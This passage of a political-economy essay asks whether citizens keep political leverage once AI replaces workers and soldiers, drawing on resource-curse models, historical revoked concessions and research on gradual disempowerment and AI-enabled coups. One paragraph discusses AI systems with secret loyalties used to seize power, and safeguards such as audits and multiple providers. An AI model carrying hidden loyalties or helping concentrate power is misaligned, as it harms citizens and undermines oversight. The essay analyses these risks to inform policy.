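Some countries with great natural wealth have stayed democratic. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969. Diamonds have paid for much of Botswana's government, but the country has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and its ruling party gave up power after losing in 2024. Wiens (2013), in *Natural Resources and Institutional Development*, uses a formal model to explain why resource wealth affects countries differently. In the model, leaders who face few limits when the money arrives have little reason to accept new ones, so the outcome depends on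 how well institutions restrained them beforehand.

This is encouraging for countries that already have strong courts and legislatures, but a history of democracy doesn't guarantee that it will last. Venezuela held competitive elections for 40 years from 1958 while it depended on oil, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro. Norway also still relies on Norwegian nurses, soldiers and taxpayers, so it hasn't faced the situation that worries Kulveit and colleagues.

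Voters don't need a job to have influence. Most retired Americans do no paid work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions and health insurance, which make up about a third of federal spending. If AI did most of the work, society might treat everyone somewhat like a pensioner. But today's retirees live under a government that working people still staff and defend, and younger voters expect to need the same benefits. Their example therefore doesn't show that a whole population could keep political power without working.

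Elections also help people act together. If a president cancels one or ignores its result, everyone learns at the same moment that he has broken the rules, and each person can expect others to protest. This coordination protects democracy only while protests, or officials who side with the protesters, can still threaten him.

Rulers may keep independent courts for a different reason, which is to attract investment. *Guarding the Guardians*, by the economists Bernardo Guimaraes and Kevin Sheedy, presents a model in which rulers share power because investors would otherwise fear that the government would seize their property. In this model, rulers gain more from independent courts and parliaments as long-term investments become more profitable. AI needs enormous long-term investments, so a ruler who wanted data centers would have a reason to keep courts that bind him. But those courts might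 do little for anyone except the owners of data centers, since a ruler could respect property while taking away the right to protest.

Powerful people also disagree with each other, and one side may want the public's help. The safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose depend on keeping power divided. Developers would give several parties access to their best systems and audit them for secret loyalties, while governments would buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers. Plotters would also have reason to distrust their own AI systems. A reader points out in a comment on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* that coup leaders would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to control those systems at the same time. That risk might deter a cautious general, but many generals in history have not been cautious.

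Division among the powerful helps the public only if someone needs the public's support. For example, two companies competing for the president's favor may both ignore voters, but two presidential candidates competing for votes can't.

One objection is that AI will spread slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that its effects will take decades, because organizations have to change how they work and people have to learn to trust new systems. Even in *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Slow adoption would give voters many elections to respond. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't depend on speed, and they worry that a slow change gives people no obvious moment to resist. Slow adoption is therefore a better answer to *AI 2027* than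 to *Gradual Disempowerment*.

### Would rules made now last?

If the public's leverage might decline, people who want strict AI laws have a reason to pass them soon. *Position* argues that governments must adopt its token tax before they lose all incentive to look after their citizens. A later government would probably keep the tax because it brings in money, but it might cut the spending on citizens. The tax would also make the state depend more on AI and less on workers, and a similar dependence on oil leads oil states to lose interest in their citizens.

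Rulers often revoke concessions once the pressure that produced them ends. In June 1381, English peasants marched on London, and King Richard II agreed to abolish serfdom and let them rent land at fourpence an acre. Once they had gone home, he broke all his promises, withdrew their pardons and had surviving leaders executed. In 1781, rebels in what is now Colombia came close to Bogotá, and the archbishop accepted all 35 of their demands, including an end to the government's tobacco monopoly. After fresh troops arrived, the government revoked the agreement and hanged four rebels.

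Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Theory of Political Transitions*, argue that redistribution today doesn't guarantee redistribution later, because the threat of revolution often passes. A ruler can make a promise of future redistribution more believable by giving away the power to break it. They explain the spread of the vote this way (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000). A ruler can reverse a wage increase, but once ordinary people can vote, they help decide future wages and taxes. In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson compare this to a customer giving a trader a postdated check, which the trader can cash without asking again.

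The public could also lose its vote in a coup. The rich may support one if democracy takes too much from them, and *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) finds that democracy is less likely to last in very unequal societies. If AI greatly increased inequality and reduced the need for soldiers, the rich would have more reason to support a coup, and it would be easier to carry out.

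This suggests that AI rules would last longest if they preserved the public's leverage rather than only granting a benefit. If a law paid displaced workers $2,000 a month, a later Congress could still cut the payment. A law that keeps people in charge of weapons, or prevents any one company from supplying all of the government's AI, leaves more people able to refuse to cooperate when someone tries to change the other laws. Such a law has to take effect before the weapons and contracts are in place, because removing them later would require the agreement of whoever controls them.

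Inertia would help, because laws are hard to repeal as well as to pass. Germany's nuclear exit, for example, outlasted public support for it. But inertia works only while officials obey the law. A president who could have AI systems carry out his orders might ignore a rule instead of repealing it, because nobody could make him follow it.

Legislators who act early may choose the wrong rules because they don't yet understand the technology, and if those rules are hard to repeal, the mistakes will also be hard to correct. For instance, requiring human control of every weapon might leave a country unable to stop a fast automated attack.

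How much the public should give up to keep its leverage depends on how quickly that leverage is disappearing, which people could partly measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labor's share of the economy, AI's share, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Labor's share could be a late warning, because a government might automate its police long before AI replaced most workers. The number of people a government needs to carry out an unpopular order would be a more direct measure, but governments have little reason to publish it.
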